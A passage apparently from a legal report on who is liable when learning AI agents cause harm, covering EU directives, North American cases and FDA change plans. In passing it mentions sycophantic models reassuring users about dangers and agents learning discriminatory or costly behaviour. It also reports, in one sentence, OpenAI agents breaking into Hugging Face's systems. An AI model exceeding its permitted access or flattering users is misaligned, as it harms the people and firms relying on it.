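The model is a component of the agent. The model's vendor is liable if a defect in the model made the agent defective, provided that the software firm built the model in or agreed to its use. As a component manufacturer, the vendor has a defense under Article 11(1)(f) if the defect is attributable to the agent's design or to instructions the software firm gave the vendor.

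That defense would probably succeed for the burn, because the software firm designed the memory that led to the dangerous reply. But the choice of model also mattered in the experiments with hand-written memories. If most models would have warned the customer despite the notes and this one didn't, she has some basis for arguing that the model itself was defective.

A faulty model update would be easier to attribute. Suppose the model vendor released a version as sycophantic as the GPT-4o update of April 2025, and it reassured the customer without being influenced by the notes. The model vendor would be the obvious defendant, and it couldn't argue that the defect arose later, because it supplied the update. The software firm would also be liable. It built its agent on the "latest" model name, and so arguably consented to whatever the model vendor supplied under that name.

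The retailer is normally not a manufacturer, but it is liable as one if it presents itself as the manufacturer by putting its name or trademark on the product. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) warns companies that sell agents under their own brand about this rule. The retailer doesn't sell its agent, but many shops give their chat agents the shop's name and colors, and it is uncertain whether that is enough to make them liable as manufacturers. A small line naming the software firm might help the retailer, since customers would be less likely to think the shop had made the agent.

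The retailer also becomes a manufacturer if it substantially modifies the agent outside the software firm's control and then puts it back into service. Letting the agent learn wouldn't count, because the software firm consented to that by designing it to learn. Removing a safety rule that the firm had told the retailer to keep might count as such a modification.

This provision is hard to reconcile with the definition of control. If a vendor has control whenever it can send updates, then no modification of an internet-connected agent happens outside the vendor's control, and the rule would rarely apply to modern software. A court could avoid this result by asking whether the vendor authorized or consented to the particular modification. The preamble supports this approach, since it refers to a modification "made outside the control of the original manufacturer".

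Finally, the retailer might be liable as a distributor if the customer can't identify any responsible firm in the EU. She can ask the retailer to name such a firm or its own supplier, and it has one month to do so. This helps a customer who didn't know that either vendor existed, but only if the court accepts that a shop distributes an agent by letting customers use it on its website.

| Firm | Why it might be liable | Its best defense | Likely result for the burn |
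|---|---|---|---|
| Software firm | It manufactured the agent | The agent supplied only information, or the defect came from notes it didn't control | Liable |
| Model vendor | It manufactured a component | The software firm's design caused the defect | Probably not liable, unless a faulty model update contributed |
| Retailer | Its brand is on the agent, or it substantially modified the agent | It only used the agent as supplied | Probably not liable under the directive |

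The customer may still have a claim against the retailer under ordinary national law. Because she bought the appliance there, she may be able to sue under the contract. She could also argue that the retailer was negligent in letting an unsupervised agent answer safety questions. The directive leaves these claims intact but does not help her prove them.

### Who pays in the end

Suppose a court awards the customer €90,000 and finds both vendors liable. Their liability is joint and several, so she can collect the full amount from either. If the software firm pays, it can seek a contribution from the model vendor under national law. The same rules apply to the appliance's manufacturer if a defect in the appliance also caused the injury.

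The retailer's carelessness doesn't reduce the software firm's liability to the customer, because under Article 13 a manufacturer remains fully liable even if a third party's act or omission contributed to the harm. The directive's right of recourse covers only other firms that are liable under it, so the software firm may need a contract or national law to recover anything from a negligent retailer. The customer's own fault can reduce her award. A court is unlikely to blame her for believing the agent, but it might blame her for continuing to use an appliance that had started to smoke.

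No contract can limit the manufacturer's liability to the injured person, and national law can't cap it either. A notice in the chat window that the agent "can make mistakes" therefore wouldn't protect the software firm. The firms can still divide the cost among themselves. A special rule lets the finished product's manufacturer agree not to seek recourse from a small software company that supplied a component. A ten-person company that sells a memory module could ask for such a promise, but a leading model vendor is much too large to qualify.

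### National laws before the deadline

The customer's case also depends on where she sues, because each member state must write the directive into its own law by December 9, 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey published less than four months before the deadline, found that only three countries had finished: Hungary in December 2025, Lithuania in June 2026 and Croatia in July. Twelve others had drafts, including Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Poland. Seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had shown no public progress.

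Some of these countries may have finished during the autumn, but Austria seems certain to be late. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on December 4 that public consultation on Austria's draft had ended on November 12 and that the government hadn't yet sent a bill to parliament. Until a late country acts, an injured person would generally have to rely on its existing product liability law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

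The new national laws will also differ slightly. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) lists nine countries that keep the development risk defense, including Germany and the Netherlands. Finland's draft has no such defense, so a vendor there couldn't argue that a learned defect was impossible to discover. Denmark's draft expressly lets courts order a defendant to compile new documents from existing information, while Finland's limits orders to evidence that already exists. A Danish court might therefore require a readable history of what changed in the agent's memory. Reed Smith adds that Finland and Sweden propose making it easier to presume a defect in technically complex cases. The directive may not allow that, since it generally forbids countries from giving claimants more or less protection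 than it provides.

### The retailer's €400,000

The retailer cannot recover the refunds under the directive, because only natural persons can claim and the retailer is a company. A shopkeeper trading under her own name couldn't recover them either. The directive covers injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, and its preamble excludes *pure economic loss*, which is financial loss without any of these. Granting refunds too freely also isn't a safety defect.

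The software firm would still owe the retailer nothing under the directive even if it had full control of the agent, read every note and ignored the growing number of refunds. It would also owe nothing if the agent had instead deleted the retailer's sales records, because the directive excludes data used for professional purposes.

The retailer would have to rely on its contract with the software firm or on national rules about negligence. Consumers who lose money through an agent are in a similar position. If a shopping agent learns to choose overpriced goods, its users can't recover the extra cost under the directive. ActuIA says the American bank JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes.

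### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

On September 28, 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that product liability doesn't cover. Two years earlier, the European Parliament had asked for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems, but the Commission chose a milder approach that kept the need to prove fault. According to the law firm Wiggin, the proposal had two main tools for claims outside contracts. Courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems, and under certain conditions they would have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output.

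The proposal also covered harm to companies, as Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* reported. The retailer would probably have gained little from this. Its agent isn't high-risk, so the disclosure tool wouldn't have applied. Its natural claim against the software firm is under their contract, and the proposal didn't cover contractual claims. To claim outside the contract, it would still have had to prove fault and find a national law that compensates pure economic loss.

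The burned customer would have gained more from the lost proposal, especially against the retailer. If she proved that the retailer had carelessly failed to supervise its agent, the court might have presumed that this failure led to the dangerous reply. The proposal mattered most for claims against deployers, because the Product Liability Directive is mainly useful against manufacturers.

The Commission announced in its work program of February 11, 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* gives the official reason as a lack of agreement on the text, while supporters in Parliament blamed pressure from the technology industry. Members of Parliament Brando Benifei, of the Socialists, and Axel Voss, of the center-right, asked the Commission to revive the proposal. According to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict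 liability regime for high risk AI systems*, a July 2025 study for Parliament went further and recommended strict liability for high-risk AI. But Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee voted overwhelmingly in December 2025 not to challenge the withdrawal in court. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers*, thought this had probably ended the proposal for good.

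Parliament returned to the dispute in a debate on October 22, 2026. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone expects the manufacturer to pay. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish center-right member who had helped lead Parliament's work on amendments delaying parts of the AI Act, replied that Europe needs less regulation and that the Act is already a full rulebook. Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, mentioned both the Act and the Product Liability Directive. He also blamed the proposal's failure on national governments' reluctance, according to *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026).

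In an interview a few days earlier, Benifei had argued for new rules. By Soares's summary, he said that fines under the AI Act punish companies without compensating victims, and that victims still struggle to prove fault and causation when an AI system makes its own decisions. This answers Kokalari well but Síkela less well, since the Product Liability Directive doesn't require victims to prove fault and makes causation easier to prove. Van Sparrentak's comparison has the same weakness, because from December 9 much the same rules will apply to an agent that injures someone as to the charger, at least in countries that have passed the necessary laws.

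The case for new legislation is stronger for harm that the Product Liability Directive leaves out, such as discrimination, invasion of privacy and financial loss. If an agent learns to reject job applicants from one neighborhood, those applicants must rely on other laws, which may require them to prove who was at fault. The think tank CEPS (2025) argues that differing national liability rules burden European firms that build on or use AI, and favor large technology companies that have the lawyers to handle the differences. The retailer would face this burden if it ran the same agent in ten countries. The withdrawn proposal would have reduced these differences but not removed them, because it would have left countries' basic rules on fault and damage in place.

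Van Sparrentak also wants a new law to cover testing and development. Stanciuc connects this to an incident in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A manufacturer that hasn't released a product or put it into service has a complete defense under the Product Liability Directive. Hugging Face couldn't have claimed under the directive anyway, because it is a company.

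## North American lawsuits and statutes

If the retailer and its customer were in the United States or Canada, no single statute like the Product Liability Directive would govern the burn. The customer would rely mostly on judge-made law, which differs among states and provinces. Courts developed that law for factory machines, printed books and human employees, and have begun to apply it to AI, most prominently in disputes over an airline's chatbot, hiring software and a companion app. The outcome of these three disputes did not depend on a system's own learning. No American or Canadian court seems to have ruled in 2025 or 2026 on who is responsible when an update or a changed model alters an agent's behavior.

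### An airline's chatbot

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket, even after traveling, but it linked to a page that gave the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied in time, but Air Canada refused to pay.

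In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body in British Columbia, ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees. It found Air Canada liable for *negligent misrepresentation*, a careless and misleading statement that causes loss to someone who reasonably relies on it. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or a fixed page.

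The Air Canada case is the only one of the three disputes decided on the merits, but it is a weak precedent because the tribunal's decisions don't bind courts. No vendor took part, and Air Canada offered no evidence about how its chatbot worked, so the tribunal had no reason to consider whether the chatbot had changed or whether a vendor should share the cost. The tribunal also did not decide whether contract terms could have protected the airline, which relied on its terms without producing the relevant text.

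The tribunal required Air Canada to take reasonable care that its statements were accurate, and found that it had not, without asking how the airline had tested the chatbot. A retailer with good test results from week one would have a better defense than Air Canada did, but a court could still ask why it never tested the agent again. A single test at the start is hard to call reasonable care when the retailer knows the agent is learning.

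Missing records could also weaken a deployer's defense. Air Canada gave no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, so the tribunal accepted Moffatt's figure and assumed that the airline's evidence would not have helped it. A retailer that withheld its agent's logs might face the same assumption, though one that never had access to the agent's memory could at least explain why it had nothing to produce.

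### Hiring software and the law of agency

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday, which makes job screening software, rather than the employers that used it. He had applied for more than 100 jobs with those employers. He says they rejected him every time, once at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

Federal discrimination laws apply to employers and define an employer to include "any agent" of one. An agent in this legal sense is a person or firm that acts on another's behalf, not a piece of software. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday was an agent of employers. Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers gave Workday one of their traditional functions, rejecting applicants, and that Workday's software took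 part in the decisions.

Lin contrasted this with an employer using a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and discard everyone over forty. The spreadsheet's maker isn't the employer's agent, because its product only carries out the employer's rule. Lin also considered a vendor that secretly built a tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. Employers who didn't know wouldn't be liable for intentional discrimination, and without the agency theory nobody would be.

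The order dismissed Mobley's claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it had discriminated intentionally. Knowing that a tool has unequal effects is not enough to show intent. The surviving claims concern *disparate impact*, in which a practice disadvantages a protected group regardless of intent.

The defendant in *Mobley* is the vendor, and the court decided only that the case could continue. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) incorrectly describes the case as holding a company that deployed AI liable for its agent's acts. The court also repeated the established rule that an employer can't escape liability by delegating its hiring, so an applicant might be able to sue both the vendor and the employer for the same rejection.

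*Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2025), a later order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, comes closest to the problem of an agent that learns in use. Mobley alleges that one Workday tool observes which candidates an employer disfavors and then recommends fewer people like them. Workday said at a hearing that this tool only connects customers to other companies' AI, but introduced no evidence of that. It also argued that the tool's effects would vary with each employer's existing workforce, so applicants to different employers couldn't sue together.

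Lin nevertheless gave preliminary approval to a nationwide group claim for applicants aged forty and over. Workday had estimated that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the period, though only people whom its AI had scored, sorted, ranked or screened could join. Lin postponed deciding whether any bias came mainly from the employers' preferences or from Workday's algorithms.

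Workday's position seems weak if it argues that a tool which learns an employer's preferences only carries out the employer's wishes, as the spreadsheet does. The spreadsheet applies a rule that someone at the company chose, while a learning tool infers a rule that perhaps no one there has stated and that the company might reject if it were written down. The vendor also chose to have the tool learn from past decisions. But the argument about variation gets stronger as each customer's copy learns different things, because the applicants would then have to show that the learning method itself was the common policy that harmed them.

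The case has since moved further in the applicants' favor. According to HR Dive, Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age law doesn't protect job applicants from disparate impact. It cited a recent Supreme Court decision to try to overturn an earlier ruling on that point, but Lin rejected the attempt. On June 22, Lin also allowed claims under California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that a vendor acting as an employer's agent in California is directly liable for its own conduct, whether or not the deployer is liable.

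Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026) reported on July 7 that Lin had refused to let Workday appeal the age question before the case ends, and that the parties were still exchanging evidence. No court has found that Workday's tools discriminated against anyone.

### A companion app and its alleged component supplier

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google.

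In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the defendants argued that the chatbot app was a service rather than a product, and that the First Amendment protected its output as speech. Judge Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims proceed. At that stage, she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. She held that the app was a product where the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The alleged defects included the lack of age checks and the decision to give the characters human mannerisms. She was not yet prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

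The claim against Google is the most relevant to a model vendor. Under the rule that Conway applied, the supplier of a component can be liable for harm from the finished product in two situations:

- The component was itself defective and caused the harm.
- The supplier substantially participated in building the component into the product, and this made the product defective and caused the harm.

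Conway allowed the claim to continue because Garcia alleged that Google had invented and first built the underlying model, contributed intellectual property, and supplied specialized computing without which the app couldn't have existed. Publishing technology that another firm imitates would not be enough. Conway also allowed a claim that Google had knowingly assisted Character Technologies, based on internal Google research into the dangers of its own earlier model. In Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, Google's spokesperson denied that the company had created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it".

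No court will resolve that dispute unless the case reopens. In January, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the companies had agreed in principle to settle this and other suits. The court then dismissed the case and, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case for good cause. No jury decided whether the app was defective or whether Google had supplied a component. Character Technologies both built the app and ran it for consumers, so the case did not raise the question of how to divide responsibility between a vendor and a business customer.

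### When a product alters itself

American courts often follow the *Restatements*, summaries of case law that the American Law Institute publishes, though each state decides which parts to adopt. Under the Restatement on products liability, a defect must exist when the seller sells or distributes the product. The defect can be a manufacturing flaw, a poor design or an inadequate warning. To prove a poor design, the injured person usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk.

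This rule works well for a kettle, whose wiring is either safe or unsafe when it leaves the factory. It is harder to apply to the retailer's agent, which might have answered every safety question correctly on its first day and dangerously in week twelve. The customer would have to argue that the agent's capacity to learn the dangerous answer was a defect from the start. As an alternative design, she could propose an agent that ignores its old notes when a customer asks about safety, and the published experiments would help her show that the risk was foreseeable.

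The date of sale is also unclear when the retailer pays a subscription for software on someone else's servers. A court could hold that the vendor supplies a new product each day, or with each update, and judge the product as it was on the day of the burn. That would fit a learning agent better than the traditional rule does, but it isn't settled law. Updates are the easier case because the vendor deliberately supplies something new, while notes that accumulate between updates have no obvious moment of sale.

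**Alteration by the buyer** is a common defense. An older version of the Restatement, which Florida follows, makes a seller strictly liable only if the product reaches the user without substantial change. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), the buyer of a plastic-molding machine cut a hole in the machine's safety gate to suit its production, and a worker's hand went through the hole. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer wasn't liable for the design because the buyer had destroyed a safety feature, even though the manufacturer knew its customers were making such alterations.

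The retailer did nothing comparable, since the software firm had built the agent to learn. The firm would have a better argument if the retailer had deleted a rule telling the agent to pass all safety complaints to a human. Many real cases would fall between these two, such as one where the firm provided a setting for how strongly ratings influence the agent and the retailer turned it to the maximum.

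Even a real alteration doesn't always protect the manufacturer. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a teenager lost part of an arm in a meat grinder after his employer had removed the guard. The same New York court held that a manufacturer may still have to warn users about the dangers of foreseeable alterations. A software firm that knows customers often switch off a safety rule might therefore have to warn them of the consequences.

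The law on component suppliers assumes that a part stays as it was when the supplier delivered it. A valve maker can't control a valve once it's inside another company's boiler, but a model vendor keeps running its component and can replace it overnight. If a new model version made the agent reassure customers about burning appliances, that version would arguably have been defective when the vendor supplied it. If the notes were the cause, the vendor could blame the software firm's design, as it could in Europe.

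Google's alleged role in *Garcia* was unusually close, so the case doesn't mean that every model vendor substantially participates in its customers' products. Conway contrasted Google with a seat manufacturer that had worked with a car company on seats for its vehicles. Another court had found that manufacturer's role insufficient. A model vendor that sells the same interface to thousands of firms looks about as involved as the seat manufacturer, or less. A vendor that helped the software firm design its product's memory would be more exposed to liability.

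A manufacturer may have a *duty to warn* of a danger it learns about after a sale. Under the Restatement, the duty applies if a reasonable seller would give the warning. A court considers whether the seller knows or should know of a substantial risk, whether it can identify the people to warn, whether they can act on the warning, and whether the risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them. Some states recognize no such duty, or recognize it only for defects that existed at the time of sale, which would exclude some learned behavior.

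Where the duty does exist, most of these conditions are easier to meet for a hosted agent than for a kettle, because the software firm has a list of its customers and can message them all in minutes. It is harder to decide whether the firm "should know" what one retailer's agent has learned from thousands of notes. A firm that hosts the notes but never looks at them could argue that it had no reason to suspect anything. That argument would be harder to make if the firm had seen the same fault at three other retailers.

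A duty to warn doesn't require a seller to repair the product. Under the Restatement, a seller is generally liable for failing to recall a product only if the government ordered the recall, or if the seller started one voluntarily and handled it carelessly. The software firm might therefore satisfy its duty to warn by telling the retailer about the danger, even though only the firm could restore the old memory. In *Garcia*, Conway used a broader negligence rule from Florida law, under which a defendant that creates a foreseeable risk and can control it must reduce the risk or see that others take sufficient precautions. That rule suits a hosted agent better because it depends more on who can act on the danger now than on the condition of the product at sale.

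Hilbert argues that existing law can handle most AI cases because every output results from human choices about goals, training data, deployment and supervision. This argument is useful against the claim that the agent alone made the decision, but it is little help to a court in the retailer's case, where both firms made choices that led to the harm. Hilbert also lists harms that surface only after deployment as one of four remaining gaps in the law.

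### Colorado's test for learned changes

In 2024, Colorado passed the first broad American state law on high-risk AI. It covered systems that make important decisions about people, such as decisions on jobs, loans, housing and health care. Both developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Several duties depended on whether someone had made an "intentional and substantial modification" to the system. For instance, a deployer had to complete a new impact assessment within 90 days after such a modification became available.

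The Act defined the term as a deliberate change that "results in any new reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination". It excluded a change that met all of these conditions:

1. The system continued to learn after the developer supplied it or the deployer put it to use.
2. The change resulted from that learning.
3. The deployer, or a contractor working for it, had determined the change in advance in its initial impact assessment.
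4. The system's technical documentation included the change.

This resembles the EU AI Act's exemption for planned changes, except that Colorado expected the deployer to do the planning. A deployer knows its own applicants or borrowers, but it may not know how the software learns, and it would have needed the vendor's help to plan for that learning.

The definition's main clause also covered only deliberate changes, and when an agent learns a new behavior from its work, that is not a deliberate change in any ordinary sense. On that reading, unplanned learning would never have triggered a new assessment, and the exclusion would have had little effect. The exclusion makes more sense if legislators thought that choosing a system that learns was deliberate enough to count.

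Courts will probably never settle the point, because the Act never took effect. Colorado postponed it from February 1 to June 30, 2026, and then replaced it in May 2026 with Senate Bill 26-189, a narrower law on automated decisions that takes effect on January 1, 2027. The new law mainly covers telling people about such decisions and letting them challenge the results. It drops the impact assessments in which deployers would have recorded their plans for learning. The 2024 Act would not have covered the retailer's agent in any case, because refunding a kettle isn't one of the important decisions it listed.

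### The AI LEAD Act

In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, a US bill that would deal with liability more directly. It would classify AI systems as products nationwide, which would settle the question, argued at length in *Garcia*, of whether they are products or services. Developers could be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and breaking an express promise about the product, and strictly liable for unreasonably dangerous products.

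Under the bill, a deployer would be liable as if it were the developer when it caused harm by substantially modifying the system or intentionally misusing it. A substantial modification is a deliberate change by the deployer that the developer neither authorized nor reasonably anticipated. The retailer's agent learned by itself, as the software firm intended, so the software firm would remain responsible. If the retailer had deleted a safety rule and that had caused the customer's burn, the retailer would be liable as if it were the developer.

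This rule is clear for deliberate changes, but it barely addresses a deployer that fails to notice a learned one. The retailer could ignore twelve weeks of odd refunds and dangerous advice without modifying or misusing anything. An injured customer would then have to sue it under ordinary state negligence law. The bill would also restrict contract terms that unreasonably limit developers' liability, so a large vendor couldn't simply pass the risk to its customers.

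The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and has not become law. Unless Congress passes it first, it will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Members of the next Congress could reintroduce it.

### The burned customer in an American court

Suppose the customer lives in Florida and sues the software firm there. The firm could again object that its agent only gave her information, this time citing *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). In that case, two people relied on a mushroom encyclopedia, ate a poisonous species and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the book's contents weren't a product and that its publisher wasn't liable. But the court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools, and suggested that software that fails to do its job might be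 like the charts.

The agent seems closer to the chart because it answered a question about a particular appliance in a customer's home, on behalf of the shop that had sold it. The customer would also benefit from following Garcia's approach and challenging the memory design that produced the reply. Conway accepted a similar argument when she wrote that the harmful conversations were only possible because of the alleged design defects. But other judges don't have to agree with her, and no appeals court reviewed her reasoning because the case settled.

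The week-one memory could matter more in the United States than under the Product Liability Directive, because a court that requires proof that the defect existed at the time of sale may want to know what the agent was like when the retailer first got it. American courts give both sides broad access to each other's evidence before trial and can punish a firm that destroys records once it expects a lawsuit.

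Her claim against the retailer would rest on negligence. American law generally lets people recover for physical injuries they suffer by reasonably relying on false information that someone gave carelessly. *Moffatt* has no authority in Florida, but an American judge would probably also reject the argument that a shop's chat agent is responsible for its own statements. The retailer's best defense would be that it tested the agent, had no access to the notes and received no warning. The customer would reply that the retailer let the agent handle reports of overheating unsupervised for three months. Her argument seems stronger, particularly if anyone at the retailer had read even a small sample of the conversations.

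In many states, the jury assigns each party a percentage of the fault, and each defendant pays only its own share. If the customer's losses were $90,000 and the jury blamed the software firm for 60%, the retailer for 30% and the customer for 10%, she would receive $54,000 from the software firm and $27,000 from the retailer. If the software firm went bankrupt, she might get only the $27,000. Other states would let her collect more from the retailer, which could then try to recover the excess from the software firm.

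In most of Canada, she would have to prove that the software firm was negligent too, because the common-law provinces have no general strict liability for defective products. Canadian manufacturers do have a continuing duty to warn of dangers they discover after a sale.

### The refunds and the economic loss rule

The retailer would have much more trouble recovering its refunds. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), companies that had chartered oil tankers sued the maker of the ships' turbines over repairs and lost income. The US Supreme Court rejected the claims because the turbines had damaged only themselves, and it left such losses to warranty and contract law. Most states apply some version of this *economic loss rule*, which generally bars product-liability claims for purely financial loss.

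The refunds fit the rule closely because the loss was purely financial and the retailer could have negotiated protection in its contract. The software firm would owe nothing under product liability law even if it had watched the refunds rise, although in many states the retailer could have a fraud claim if the firm had lied to it about them. The customer's burn supports her own claim but doesn't help the retailer, because her injury is unrelated to the refunds.

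The retailer might cite *Mobley* to argue that the software firm is its agent. Under general agency law, an agent owes a duty of care to the firm it acts for, so this argument could in theory support a claim for the lost money. But the court in *Mobley* was interpreting the word "agent" in discrimination statutes meant to protect job applicants. The ruling doesn't establish that a software vendor owes its customers such a duty, and most vendors' contracts would disclaim it.

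The retailer also could not easily get the money back from its shoppers. The law sometimes allows a firm to recover a payment made by mistake, but the shoppers would argue that the retailer had authorized its agent to grant the refunds. Pursuing thousands of people for the price of a toaster each would also cost more than the retailer would recover.

Canadian law has a limited exception that could matter for other losses. In *Rivtow Marine v. Washington Iron Works* (1973), the makers and sellers of a barge crane knew its design was prone to dangerous cracks but didn't warn the company using it, which had to stop work during its busiest season. The Supreme Court of Canada let the company recover the additional profit it lost because the warning came too late, but not the cost of repairs. If the software firm knew about the dangerous safety advice and said nothing until the retailer had to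 shut the agent down in December, the retailer could make a similar argument about its lost holiday sales. That argument would be hard to extend to the €400,000, because overgenerous refunds put nobody in danger.

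## The FDA's pre-approved change plans for medical software

American courts usually consider a changed product after it has hurt someone, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can review a change to medical software before the manufacturer makes it. Manufacturers generally need the agency's permission to sell an AI device, and must apply again before making a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. A manufacturer can also submit a *predetermined change control plan* with the device. Once the FDA has authorized both, the manufacturer can make the changes in the plan without applying again. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, most providers of listed high-risk systems approve their own plans.

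Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) dates the first plans to around 2020. Congress wrote them into law in December 2022. The FDA's main guidance for AI is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The agency reissued it in August 2025, and that version still appears to be current in December 2026. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* lists separate guidance on plans for all medical devices among the agency's priorities for 2026.

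### The three parts of a plan

Suppose a company sells software that finds collapsed lungs on X-rays. Its plan would have these parts:

- **The description of modifications** lists each planned change and the performance that the changed software must reach. The FDA wants a small number of specific changes that the company can test. "Retrain the software on images from two more makes of X-ray machine" could qualify, but "improve accuracy" would be too vague.
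- **The modification protocol** sets out how the company will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release the update. It includes the pass marks for each test, so the company can't choose them after seeing the results.
- **The impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests will control the risks. Retraining on a new machine's images might, for instance, make the software worse on the old ones.

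The changes must keep the device within its intended use, so the company couldn't use its plan to add heart disease diagnosis. Changing the plan generally requires a new application, which stops a manufacturer from loosening its own limits when an update performs worse than it hoped.

### Automatic changes and local changes

The plan should state whether people or software will implement each change. With a manual change, an engineer might retrain the model, review the test results and release the new version. With an automatic change, also known as continuous learning, the software updates itself without a human decision. The FDA will consider plans for automatic changes, but it regards them as more complex and suggests limiting how far the changes can go.

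The plan should also distinguish changes for all users from changes for one hospital or patient. The manufacturer can test a new version once if every hospital gets the same one. But if the software adapts to each hospital, 200 hospitals could end up with 200 versions, and good results at one would be weak evidence about the others. The FDA therefore wants the manufacturer to explain which local conditions justify a different version. The retailer's agent combines the two harder cases, because it changes automatically and learns from a single shop's customers.

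### An update to a lung-disease test

Fibresolve, made by the American company Imvaria, analyzes chest scans to help doctors recognize idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. The FDA authorized it in 2024, along with a change plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the move from version 1 to version 2.

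Imvaria made the update to use a newer type of image model and to combine the scan with the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, not to fix a failure. It tested the old and new versions on the same 300 patients, whom doctors had already diagnosed, in most cases with the help of a tissue sample.

| Result | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom the software identified | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) |
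| Patients without it whom the software correctly ruled out | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) |

Like version 1, version 2 had to identify more than 30% of patients with the disease and correctly rule out more than 80% of the others. Testing also had to show that it wasn't worse than version 1 by ten percentage points or more on either measure. For patients with the disease, version 2's rate was 3.6 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.2 to +9.1. The bottom of that range is well above −10, so version 2 passed on this measure, and it passed on the other too.

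The two versions disagreed about ten patients and, judging from the figures, version 2 was right about eight of them. Eight out of ten is too few to establish that version 2 is better. The test was only meant to show that it isn't much worse, which is a reasonable but modest standard for an update.

Reusing the same patients makes the comparison fair and cheap, but a company that tried many versions on them could pick one that happened to suit those 300 people. The scans also come from a collection that ended in 2018, so they can't show how the software performs on a hospital's current patients.

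The product still includes version 1, which it uses when a patient's lung capacity value is missing, as it was for 29 of the 300. Keeping a working copy of the earlier model should also make a rollback easier for Imvaria.

Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues don't describe the release or how hospitals learned of it. The FDA recommends that manufacturers tell users in the device's labeling that the device has a change plan. After an update, manufacturers should describe in the labeling what changed, how well the device now performs and what data they used.

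### When a change fails or exceeds the plan

If version 2 had identified only 22 of the 83 patients, or 26.5%, Imvaria could not have released it under the plan. It could have kept selling version 1, because a plan permits changes but doesn't require them. To release version 2, Imvaria would almost certainly have had to submit a new application with evidence that the lower figure was acceptable.

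A change that isn't in the plan falls under the ordinary rules, so the manufacturer must apply again if the change is significant. It will probably also have to apply again if it makes a planned change but skips one of the promised tests. Releasing such a change without permission would generally make the device illegal to sell, and the FDA could seek to have it seized or ask a court to stop its distribution.

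### How many devices have plans

Few AI devices have a pre-approved change plan. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found 28 plans among 168 devices authorized in 2024 alone, or 16.7%. These counts are hard to reconcile, since they would leave only 15 plans for 2023 and 2025 combined. The studies may have selected devices or identified plans differently.

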